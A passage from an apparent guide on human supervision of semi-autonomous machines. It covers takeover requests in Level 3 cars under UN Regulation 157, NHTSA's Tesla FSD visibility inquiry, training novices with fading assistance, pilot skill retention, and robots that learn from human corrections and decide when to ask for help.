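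The bigger difficulty with a calculated budget is that a car can give ten seconds' notice only if it detects the problem at least ten seconds ahead. If it detects a blocked lane 250 metres away at 130 km/h, it has 6.9 seconds, even if it predicts that the driver will need longer. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared from the moment of detection would extend this to 9.3 seconds, and the car would reach the blockage at about 63 km/h without further action. A car that can't stop by itself should therefore start to slow when it issues the request.

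### UN Regulation 157

The UN rules for Level 3 systems account for drivers who take back control too slowly. They apply to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during its fallback manoeuvre, so that it can look for a better place to stop than its current lane.

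The sequence below is for a car travelling at 130 km/h whose driver never responds. It assumes the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the highest rate the regulation normally allows for the stop.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other entertainment on its own screens | 0 m |
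| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning and adds a vibration or other physical cue | 144 m |
| 10 seconds | May begin the fallback manoeuvre, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a stop | 524 m |

If a limit is foreseeable, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching the limit. In this example, that means at least half a kilometre before the exit. If something unexpected happens, the car must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem.

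A request to take over may come too late for the driver to help. A car at 130 km/h that detects a lorry's fallen load 200 metres ahead will reach it in 5.5 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, which is much sounder than relying on the driver to respond in time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car can stop from 130 km/h in 163 metres. The car must avoid the load itself, and the driver's response mainly determines whether the journey continues.

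Some gaps remain. If the car or the system suffers a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin its fallback without waiting ten seconds. The car can suspend a film on its own screen, but it can't control a phone in the driver's hand. And a driver who takes nearly 20 seconds to respond, as the slowest groups in the meta-analysis did on average, would be taking over a car that had just stopped on a motorway, possibly in a traffic lane. After such a stop, the car may move off only with manual input, and the driver can't use the system again until they have restarted the car.

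The regulation requires the system to handle the whole driving task, including failures, while it is active. The system remains active after a takeover request, so a crash three seconds after the request usually happens while the system is still driving. The regulation also requires a data recorder, which helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

These are technical conditions for approving a vehicle, and national law determines who pays or faces prosecution. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, but each country has to adopt the rules before anyone can use such a system on its roads. Only a few had done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. In Britain, the rules on the user-in-charge will determine who is responsible for an offence during a takeover.

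The UN forum's Regulation 185 of June 2026 covers automated driving more broadly. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the fallback requirements among the amendments made shortly before the regulation was adopted.

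### When the machine misses its own limit

The car can issue a takeover request only after it has detected a limit. If it doesn't detect that fog has blocked its cameras' view, the driver gets no warning and the time budget is zero.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software (FSD). It has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed by March 2026, FSD either failed to detect that common road conditions had impaired its vision or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In some of these crashes, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never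 detected it.

FSD is a Level 2 system, so its driver should be watching anyway and can see fog as well as the car can. But the driver can't see how much the fog is impairing the cameras, which is what matters. Someone wearing sunglasses may have a clear view of a road that the cameras can't see because of glare. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. The safety driver in Tempe also missed a failure that came without a warning.

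Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. It started work on an update to that software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

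NHTSA has upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how long FSD takes to detect poor visibility after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may be relevant to what the company knew about the limits of cameras. Tesla had until 12 August to respond.

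The nine crashes can't be used to estimate how often FSD fails to detect its limits, because NHTSA selected crashes that happened in poor visibility and has no count of the times when the warning worked. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led the company to report too few.

The case exposes a general weakness in self-monitoring. A check based on a camera's own images relies on the same images that fog or glare has spoiled. An independent source of evidence, such as a second type of sensor, would help. Glare from a low sun is partly predictable from the time, the car's position and the direction of the road, so a car could signal for help before it turns into the sun.

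A designer can also limit the machine to conditions in which it rarely has to make this judgement. BMW's Level 3 system didn't work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry temperatures, according to BMWBlog. Restrictions like these make a system safer but much less useful.

### When the human's override does harm

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, with FSD switched on. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and crashed into a house, killing someone inside.

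After a car hit a house, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reported. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data showed that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Both statements can be true, because a driver can override a system without switching it off. The investigators had not yet determined why the driver pressed the pedal or the probable cause of the crash.

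The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. When NHTSA denied a recall petition in December 2026, it said this kind of error was the likely cause of reported sudden accelerations in older Teslas, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. That petition concerned an alleged electronic fault in cars built between 2013 and 2023, so it doesn't explain the crash in Katy.

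The obvious remedy is to let the car override the driver's input. UN Regulation 157 would allow a Level 3 system to reduce or ignore an input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Pressing the accelerator may override the system's speed control, but only while the system can still meet the regulation's other requirements. These rules don't apply to FSD, which is a Level 2 system.

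However, the car may be wrong. A driver may need to accelerate off a level crossing or out of the path of a lorry, and the visibility inquiry suggests that the software sometimes detects the road poorly. If the car could ignore its driver whenever the driver's input conflicted with the software's output, the driver would lose the protection that an override is meant to provide.

However, the machine should treat the two pedals differently. Braking usually makes a mistake less harmful, while accelerating makes it worse. A car at 70 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 30. The machine should therefore accept a command to slow down readily, but on a street with a 30 mph limit it could reasonably hold back full acceleration, at least until the driver confirms it with a second deliberate action. A driver with a good reason to accelerate would lose perhaps a second. The speed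 limit on the farmer's tractor is a simpler version of this rule.

Such a rule might not have prevented the death in Katy. A driver who has confused the pedals may press harder when the car fails to slow, and a badly designed system could register the harder press as confirmation.

### Why carmakers retreated from Level 3

Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Stellantis had all developed Level 3 systems, and all three have since pulled back. Their stated reasons are mostly commercial.

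BMW introduced its system in the 7 Series in March 2024 as a €6,000 option that worked at up to 60 km/h. It dropped the option from the 2026 version, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's head of research and development said demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, S&P Global reported.

Mercedes sold a similar system, Drive Pilot, which worked only up to about 40 mph in the United States. It later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph). Its newest S-Class arrived in America without Drive Pilot. In Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, suggested that Mercedes had moved too early and needed to work on what customers wanted. Mercedes now plans to improve its Level 2 systems and then skip to Level 4 some time after 2030.

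Accounts differ on why Stellantis shelved its Level 3 driver-assistance program. Three people familiar with the matter blamed high costs, technological challenges and doubts about consumer appetite, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). A company spokesperson said the technology was ready to use and mentioned limited demand as the only reason, according to Tesla North's *Stellantis Scales Back Software Ambitions, Halts Level 3 Self-Driving Rollout* (2025).

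None of the three companies has said publicly that it withdrew because drivers took over badly. S&P Global concludes that the early systems worked technically but didn't make commercial sense. In *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), the analyst firm TechInsights blames the weak sales on the price and the narrow range of conditions, but also describes the underlying handover problem as "managed rather than solved".

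The commercial explanation is probably right but incomplete. A system that costs €6,000 and works only in slow motorway traffic in good weather saves its owner little effort, even if every takeover goes perfectly. The handover problem also contributes to both the cost and the low demand. A Level 3 car has to keep driving safely while the human gets ready, and stop by itself if nobody responds. This requires expensive sensors and extensive testing, and is easiest to guarantee at low speed on a few well-known roads. Each time the car leaves those conditions, the driver has to stop what they are doing and take over. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons customers were disappointed.

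Liability also gives manufacturers a reason to choose Level 2 over Level 3. A manufacturer that is liable for its car's driving has good reason to restrict where the car may drive itself. At Level 2, it can offer hands-free driving on far more roads with cheaper equipment, and the driver remains responsible. S&P Global expects sales of advanced Level 2 systems to grow much faster than those of Level 3 until 2030.

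Going back to Level 2 doesn't make takeovers easier. Under the UN rules, a Level 3 driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop, while a Level 2 driver has no such guarantee and may get no warning at all. Mercedes's plan to move to Level 4 would avoid the problem. Until then, its customers will have to supervise a car that can do more of the driving, on more kinds of road, than Drive Pilot did.

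## Teaching a person to operate a semi-autonomous machine

Ten seconds' notice to take over is of little use to a driver who can't drive well. Someone who learned in a car that steers itself may have had little practice steering.

Suppose the farmer hires a nineteen-year-old who has never driven a tractor. She could switch on the automatic steering and let him pick up the rest as he goes. He would sow straight rows on his first morning, but it's less clear what he would learn.

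He has to learn to steer, stop and position the tractor by hand. He also has to learn to supervise it, watching the right things and stepping in early enough, and to know its limits, above all that it will drive into a person without slowing down. Automatic steering gives him no practice at steering, and he spends many hours watching a machine that does nothing wrong. If something lies in the tractor's path once every 200 hours on average, he has about an 18% chance of meeting at least one obstacle in a 40-hour week. After a week without one, he may conclude that there is nothing to look out for.

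A novice can probably learn manual skill safely on a machine that does part of the work, as long as the machine helps less as they improve and someone tests them without its help. Ordinary use is a poor way to learn the other two things because the machine so rarely fails, so a trainer has to stage failures.

### Why help can prevent learning

According to the guidance hypothesis, help that corrects people's errors improves their performance while it lasts, but they come to rely on it and don't learn what they would need without it. The idea goes back to Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter's 1984 review of experiments on feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro describe its findings in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (1988). Researchers had long known that people improve faster when they hear their score after every attempt, but almost all of the experiments had measured performance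 only during practice. In the few that tested people again on a later day without feedback, the result reversed. People who had heard their score after only 10% of attempts did worse in practice but markedly better in the later test than people who had heard it every time.

Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that people who are always told their score don't learn to detect their own errors. The trainee has the same problem if the tractor corrects every drift before he can feel it.

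The early experiments did not control for practice. Everyone received ten scores, so the people who heard 10% of their scores made ten times as many attempts as those who heard all of them. Any advantage they had may have come from the extra practice. Schmidt and Shapiro ran a fairer test in which 48 students tried to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two of the three groups made 102 attempts each, with one hearing its time after every attempt and the other after every third. Two days later, the group with less feedback made slightly smaller errors, but the difference could easily have been chance. Schmidt and Shapiro still thought their experiments as a whole supported the hypothesis.

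Later evidence on reducing feedback is also weak. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled 37 studies with 1,145 participants. People given less frequent feedback did better by 0.21 standard deviations in tests about a day later and by 0.06 in immediate tests, but the difference between those two advantages could easily be due to chance.

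Physical help may hinder learning more than information does. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994), people practised moving to a target while being either physically guided or told their results. They received either kind of help often or on a schedule that gradually reduced it. Those who received frequent physical guidance, which a self-steering tractor also gives, remembered the movement worst.

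### Steering help that did teach

Steering may be an exception. Marchal Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2008), in *Haptic Guidance Can Enhance Motor Learning of a Steering Task*, taught people to drive a simulated vehicle with a robotic steering wheel that pushed their hands in the right direction. The learners avoided large errors in training and then steered slightly better without help than people who had practised without guidance. Learners whose wheel pushed only as firmly as their errors required did slightly better still, though this extra advantage soon disappeared with more practice.

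The benefit of guidance can last at least a week. Marchal Crespo, McHughen and colleagues (2010) found that guidance improved longer-term retention for young drivers and some older ones, and that people who started with less skill benefited more. *Bayesian Estimation of Potential Performance Improvement Elicited by Robot-Guided Training* likewise reports that guidance improved both the position and the timing of beginners' movements but hardly changed those of skilled participants. Guidance also works outside simulators. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, a joystick that guided the hand helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair.

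Timing probably explains this. Beginners tend to turn too late, and it's hard to tell them in words when to start, but they can feel it when the wheel begins to move at the right moment. This fits the guidance hypothesis if help teaches people when it gives them information they lack, and stops teaching them when it merely does the work for them. A trainee may learn something useful from feeling the tractor begin its turn at the end of a row, but he probably learns much less from the hundredth turn.

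### Help that fades

In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 48 people on a simulated racetrack. The software controlled the speed while the participants learned to steer. Everyone drove eight runs alone, then 25 training runs, then eight more alone after a ten-minute break. One group trained without help. A second had full help throughout, with the wheel cancelling the driver's own force and following the software's line. For the third, help faded from 100 to 0 as the drivers improved.

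The fading rule compares the score from each run with a pass mark of 90 out of 100. A driver who scores 96 gets nine points less help on the next run, and one who scores 70 gets 16 points more. The software then adjusts both drivers' help towards a planned curve, with upper and lower limits, so that even a struggling driver finishes the course with no help.

| Training | Average score alone, before | Score near the end of training | Average score alone, after |
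|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5 | about 70 | 68.0 |
| Full help | 39.2 | about 95 | 63.4 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | about 85 | 86.8 |

The drivers who had full help seemed to be the best during training, but not after the help stopped. An instructor who judged them by their training runs would have passed the wrong people.

People who practised with full help gained about 24 points, as did people who practised alone, although a strict reading of the guidance hypothesis implies that full help should have left them worse off. The fading group gained 37 points. It finished 19 to 23 points ahead of the other groups, but it happened to start ahead, so its real advantage was nearer 13 points. Its drivers also completed every lap of the final test.

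A fixed plan for fading ignores where the learner is having trouble. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for drone racing that adjusts its help from moment to moment. It mixes the commands of an expert program with the learner's:

command sent to the drone = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

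The value λ sets how control is divided between an expert program, which flies alone at λ = 1, and the learner, who flies alone at λ = 0. The coach estimates the learner's skill at each gate from how long they take to reach it, then sets λ separately for rolling and turning. Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners and rewarded it for improving their skill rather than for fast laps flown with its help. It could therefore earn a reward by letting a learner fail, if the failure improved their skill. After a crash, the learner restarts one gate earlier to retry that section.

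Thirty-three people trained for about 40 minutes in a simulator. With the adaptive coach, their unaided lap times fell by 27.9% on average and they made 3.5 fewer errors per lap. Lap times fell by 11.3% with a version of the fading scheme from *Cyber Racing Coach* and by 6.2% with a copilot that intervened just enough to prevent errors, but neither of these gains was statistically reliable. The differences between the three methods weren't statistically reliable either, with only 11 people in each group. Nobody practised without a coach, so the experiment can't show whether any of the coaches worked better than ordinary practice.

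The machine can also help with the controls that a beginner isn't ready for. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) compared how people drove a simulated racetrack with and without assistance, to find the control each person could improve on most. During five minutes of practice, the learner had full use of that control, such as the throttle, while the software did 80% of the work on the others. Lap times then fell by 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for people who practised without assistance. Similarly, the trainee on the tractor could steer by hand while the machine holds the speed, then control the speed while the machine steers.

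Some of the same researchers later tried steering learners towards the situations they could learn most from. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates how much better a learner would do from a given position with help than without. The gap is small where the task is already easy or so hard that help makes no difference, so the software guides learners towards the positions in between. Sixty people tried racing or parallel parking in a simulator. In racing, those who practised alone improved their lap times most, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. Learners with the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those with constant assistance.

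In a simulator those collisions are harmless, so a learner there may as well practise alone and crash. On a real machine they do serious harm, which is the best argument for assisted learning. It is worth using there if it teaches nearly as well as solo practice with far fewer accidents.

These coaching experiments all tested people within minutes or hours of training, so they can't show whether any learning lasted until the next day. The guidance hypothesis is mostly about that kind of retention, and *Proximal State Nudging* calls for longer studies of it.

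Learners' own opinions are a poor substitute for a test. In *Hand by Hand* (2025), people who learned an operating task with a device that used electrical muscle stimulation generally rated it helpful. Their times improved more on average than those of people who trained alone, but their results varied so much that the difference wasn't significant. Learners can also fail to notice progress during practice. One person learning to steer in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* felt no better while practising but was sure afterwards that the steering had improved.

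### Learning to supervise and to know the limits

Telling people about a machine's limits is necessary but has little effect by itself. In the Volvo test-track experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object they were looking at, although the researchers had warned them that the car might not handle it. A written test on the car's limits would presumably not have identified these drivers.

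Practice seems to work better than reading, at least for teaching people to take back control. Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2018), in *Get ready for automated driving using Virtual Reality*, prepared 60 people for a Level 3 car with a user manual, a simple simulator or a virtual-reality headset. In a later simulated drive, people who had practised responding to takeover requests took over faster than those who had read the manual. But they had just learned to expect these requests, so the drive is weak evidence of how people would respond to one after six uneventful months.

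People's knowledge of a machine's limits also fades if nothing reminds them. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 people drive a simulator with adaptive cruise control three times over six weeks. Beforehand, some read an accurate description of the system, some read one that left out its problems, and others read about problems that never occurred. Their ideas of how the system worked gradually converged as they used it. Trust fell among people who met problems they hadn't read about, and grew among those who had read the accurate description. But limits that people had read about and never experienced tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

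The most dangerous limits are usually the ones that people seldom experience, which makes them awkward to teach. The trainee will find out by himself that the steering wanders when the satellite signal is poor, but he must not be left to discover that the tractor doesn't stop for people. The farmer could show him by standing a straw dummy in the row and letting the tractor flatten it while they both watch from the cab. She could repeat this every few months, putting the dummy somewhere he doesn't expect it and having him keep his foot near the brake.

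Airlines have given pilots intense and recurring training for decades, while car buyers mostly get a manual. Flemisch and colleagues credit the pilots' training with keeping commercial aviation fairly safe despite confusing automation, and they advise against giving that kind of automation to people with less training.

### What experienced operators lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) directly tested Bainbridge's worry that people who only monitor a machine lose the skill to run it. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position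 without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) found more decline in manual flying skill itself. It measured how far 126 airline pilots strayed from the correct path while flying a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

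The two results are compatible, because an examiner may pass a pilot whose flying has become slightly rougher, while a precise measurement detects the change. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the gap. But it's the most natural explanation, and an encouraging one, because operators can get more practice. An hour of manual work every few weeks probably maintains an operator's skill better than relying on twenty years' experience.

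The pilots' results in the 747 simulator suggest that the farmer should use that hour to practise more than driving a few straight rows with automatic steering switched off. She should also find her place in the field without the screen, work out which row comes next and check whether the drill is sowing at the right rate.

### Containing a learner's mistakes

A beginner has to make mistakes, and the trainer has to keep them cheap. There are several ways to do this, and they leave different gaps:

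| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves untaught or unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | All physical harm | The feel of the real machine, and fear |
| Instructor with a second set of controls | Mistakes that the instructor notices in time | How to cope alone |
| Limits on speed or place | Fast crashes, and crashes into other people | Conditions outside the limits |
| Simplified controls | Loss of control through clumsy handling | Handling an ordinary machine |

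*Safety Drivers for Robocars* includes a first-person account of a learner swerving away from the first car that ever overtook him, and his instructor using the second brake pedal. Some surgical robots have a second console, from which an experienced surgeon can take the instruments back from a trainee. Taking over works well when the trainee's hand is moving slowly the wrong way, but it can't undo a cut the trainee has already made.

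The instructor is also a supervisor, so the risk may rise as the learner becomes nearly competent and the instructor begins to relax. Even after watching a trainee drive well for a week, a farmer in the passenger seat should probably not answer messages during the drive.

Speed limits protect people even when nobody is paying attention. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a tractor at 5 km/h needs a quarter of the distance it needs at 10 km/h. The trainee also has twice as long to notice a problem. But he may get used to checking less often than normal work requires, so the farmer should raise the limit in small steps.

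Simplified controls reduce the need for training the most, because they remove some of the skill that the operator would otherwise need. In July 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a rule on light sport aircraft that creates a category for aircraft with simplified controls. The pilot of such an aircraft chooses the flight path without directly moving the control surfaces or setting the engine power. The design must prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does, and must give the pilot a quick and safe way to end the flight. Ordinary helicopters are notoriously hard to hover, but the rule lets holders of a sport pilot certificate, which requires less training than a private licence, fly helicopters that have simplified controls.

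This is a reasonable exchange if the automation is reliable enough that nobody will need the missing skill. The pilot has no manual method to fall back on, so the designer has to deal with problems that pilots used to be trained to handle. It would be a bad exchange if the machine returned control to the human in difficult moments. Someone who learns on simplified controls should also count as a beginner on an ordinary machine, however many hours they have flown. The rule partly addresses this by requiring training for the particular model.

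### A staged programme for the trainee

The farmer could combine these methods in stages. The thresholds below are illustrative, and she would have to adjust them to her land and tractor. The trainee takes each driving test at least a day after his last practice, so that it measures what he has retained. The steering help is off during each test unless the test concerns supervision.

| Stage | Test before he enters it | What he may do | What sends him back |
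|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yard | Explains what the tractor can't detect and shows how to stop it | Drive by hand at up to 5 km/h, with the farmer in the cab | Confusing the pedals ends the day's driving, and he repeats the test |
| 2. Field, by hand | From 10 km/h, stops within 5 metres of a signal in 19 tries out of 20 | Cultivate and sow by hand, with the farmer in the cab | Two late stops in one day |
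| 3. Automatic steering, accompanied | Keeps within 30 cm of a 200-metre line by hand | Sow with automatic steering while the farmer stages surprises | Missing a dummy, or looking away for more than five seconds |
| 4. Alone, with limits | Stops for 20 dummies out of 20, spread over three weeks | Work by day in fenced fields that the farmer has checked that morning | A near miss, new software or an unfamiliar implement |
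| 5. Normal work | Completes 100 hours at stage 4 and passes another surprise test | Work in any field, with an hour by hand every month | Three months away from the tractor, or a failed yearly test |

The learner drives by hand first because otherwise he couldn't tell good automatic steering from bad. If he struggles to hold a line at stage 2, the farmer could let the tractor steer for a few rows while the learner rests his hands on the wheel, then switch the automatic steering off again. That would show him the timing without letting him depend on the help.

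Someone who stops for all 20 dummies in the stage 4 test could still plausibly miss one obstacle in seven. He would have to stop for about 149 in a row to show with 95% confidence that he misses no more than one in 50, the rate the farmer needed to keep her own risk acceptable. He would also be unusually alert during the test because he knows that there are dummies about. The farmer should therefore rely mainly on the fence and her morning check to keep people out of his way at stage 4, and use the test to catch bad habits.

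A hundred hours without a near miss prove even less. If an obstacle appears once every 200 hours on average, there is about a 60% chance that the trainee meets none in 100 hours. The surprise test at the end matters more than the hours, and the farmer should keep staging surprises after the trainee passes it.

Moving a trainee back a stage shouldn't be a punishment. If it lowers his pay or embarrasses him, he will stop reporting near misses, and his trainer needs those reports more than she needs him at stage 5.

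A drone operator could follow the same plan, starting in a simulator and then flying over an empty field with an instructor who holds a linked controller, but the test of manual skill would have to be harder. When the tractor's automation fails, the trainee can usually make things safe by braking, so stopping is the only manual skill he must have. A small drone that loses its satellite position may drift with the wind, and its operator has to fly it back or land it by hand. Before flying alone, the operator should be able to do this after the instructor switches off position hold without warning.

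## Letting the machine ask for help and learn from corrections

The farmer's tractor makes the same mistakes every season, however often she corrects it, but other machines can learn from corrections. Suppose she buys a small robot that steers by camera and hoes the weeds between rows of sugar beet. Its software improves when she takes over with the joystick.

Researchers call a semi-autonomous robot human-gated if its supervisor decides when to intervene, and robot-gated if it asks the supervisor to take over. The supervisor of a human-gated robot has to watch it the whole time, and people are bad at watching a machine that is usually right. The supervisor of a robot-gated one can do something else, but the robot has to detect when it is in trouble, which machines sometimes fail to do.

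### Learning from corrections

The simplest way to teach the robot is to record the farmer hoeing a few rows by joystick and train the software to copy her. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. But she rarely lets the hoe drift, so her recordings contain almost no examples of how to correct it. Once the robot is 10 cm off its line, it has little to copy and will probably drift further.

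Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, one would expect a single mistake if mistakes did not lead to others, but in the worst case there are 100, one at every step.

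Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is a loop:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. When the policy only copied the expert, the kart kept falling off, and more laps of expert driving didn't help because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

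Step 3 is awkward on a real machine because the expert has to steer while the machine ignores the steering, or while control switches between them at random. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer worse under these conditions because the controls seem to lag. In their human-gated version, the human watches, takes over when the machine gets into an unsafe position, and keeps sole control until the machine is safe again. The software learns from these recoveries.

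Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while a policy that only copied the expert had one collision and left the road six times. They acknowledge that these numbers are too small to prove much. They also warn that the method is unsuitable where a human can't recognise danger and react quickly. Fast roads may be such a place, given the Volvo drivers who hit an object they were looking at.

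### Robots trained on interventions

Newer systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. The robot can therefore become better than its teacher. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, taught robot arms to fit a timing belt, assemble a computer motherboard and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. An operator typically gave 20 to 30 demonstrations, then corrected the robot with a hand controller as it practised. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. Policies trained only to imitate people, with the same amount of human data, succeeded about half as often on average. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses a similar method, with 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks.

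The operator of such a system has to watch throughout and correct often. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automated most of the correcting. Their robot arm learned to move a ring, insert a tube, plug in a USB connector, wipe a whiteboard and fold a towel. A scheduler gives control to the learning policy, to a routine that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or to a program that combines ready-made movements for the task. The human steps in mainly for safety. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. Lin and colleagues compared the result with Luo's system, HIL-SERL, and with two others that automate part of the correcting:

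| System | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

On the ring task, which took longest, the human controlled the arm for about 24 seconds in 131 minutes. But across the five tasks, the policy had help from the human or the two software helpers for 56% of the training steps. When the researchers removed the task program, the trained policy failed every time on both of the tasks they checked. Much of the human's work had moved from the joystick to programming, which the intervention rate doesn't include. Somebody also had to stand by for emergencies.

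The scheduler sometimes withholds help for a period to test what the policy can do alone, which any trainer could copy. It lengthens these periods after a run of successes and shortens them if the arm strays too far. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate in tests without help rose from zero to 88%.

The timing of a correction also affects what the robot learns. If the farmer always waits until the hoe has cut into the beet, the robot gets many examples of recovering from a mistake and few of avoiding one. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows the operator the robot's planned movement, so the operator can correct it before the robot moves. Robots trained on these early corrections made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots trained on late ones.

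### Deciding when to ask

A robot-gated machine needs a threshold of doubt above which it asks for help. Kelly and colleagues derived one from the human's behaviour. They trained several networks on the same task and used the disagreement between them as a measure of doubt. The software recorded the doubt each time the human took over, and the threshold was the average over the last quarter of these takeovers. In simulation, the car collided a twelfth as often when it started in positions where its doubt was below the threshold as in positions where it was above. A slightly higher threshold classed dangerous positions as safe, and a slightly lower one did the reverse.

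Doubt of this kind mostly detects unfamiliar situations, but familiar ones can also be risky, as when a hoe passes a centimetre from a beet plant. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the robot ask for help when a situation is either novel or risky. It judges risk with a second model, which estimates the robot's chance of completing its task from that situation. The operator sets how often the robot should ask, and if that is 1% of time steps, the software sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values recorded so far. To prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth, the robot resumes only when the risk is well below the level that triggers a request.

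On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a human-gated version. Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. When the robots asked for help, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, and the people played a memory game between requests. When people had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, the average was 5.1, even though they had no game to distract them.

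A budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how often it fails. If the software recalculates its thresholds after a week in a difficult field, the 99th percentile of risk will be higher, so the robot will carry on in situations where it would have asked for help a week earlier.

An operator who knows what mistakes cost can set the threshold directly. Suppose a call takes £1 of the farmer's time and an uncorrected mistake destroys £50 of beet. If the robot estimates the probability of a mistake as p, asking is worthwhile when

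p × £50 > £1

which means when p is above 2%. The invented figures below cover 1,000 decisions, 20 of which would be mistakes without her help:

| Ask when the risk exceeds | Calls | Needless calls | Mistakes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 12 | £612 |
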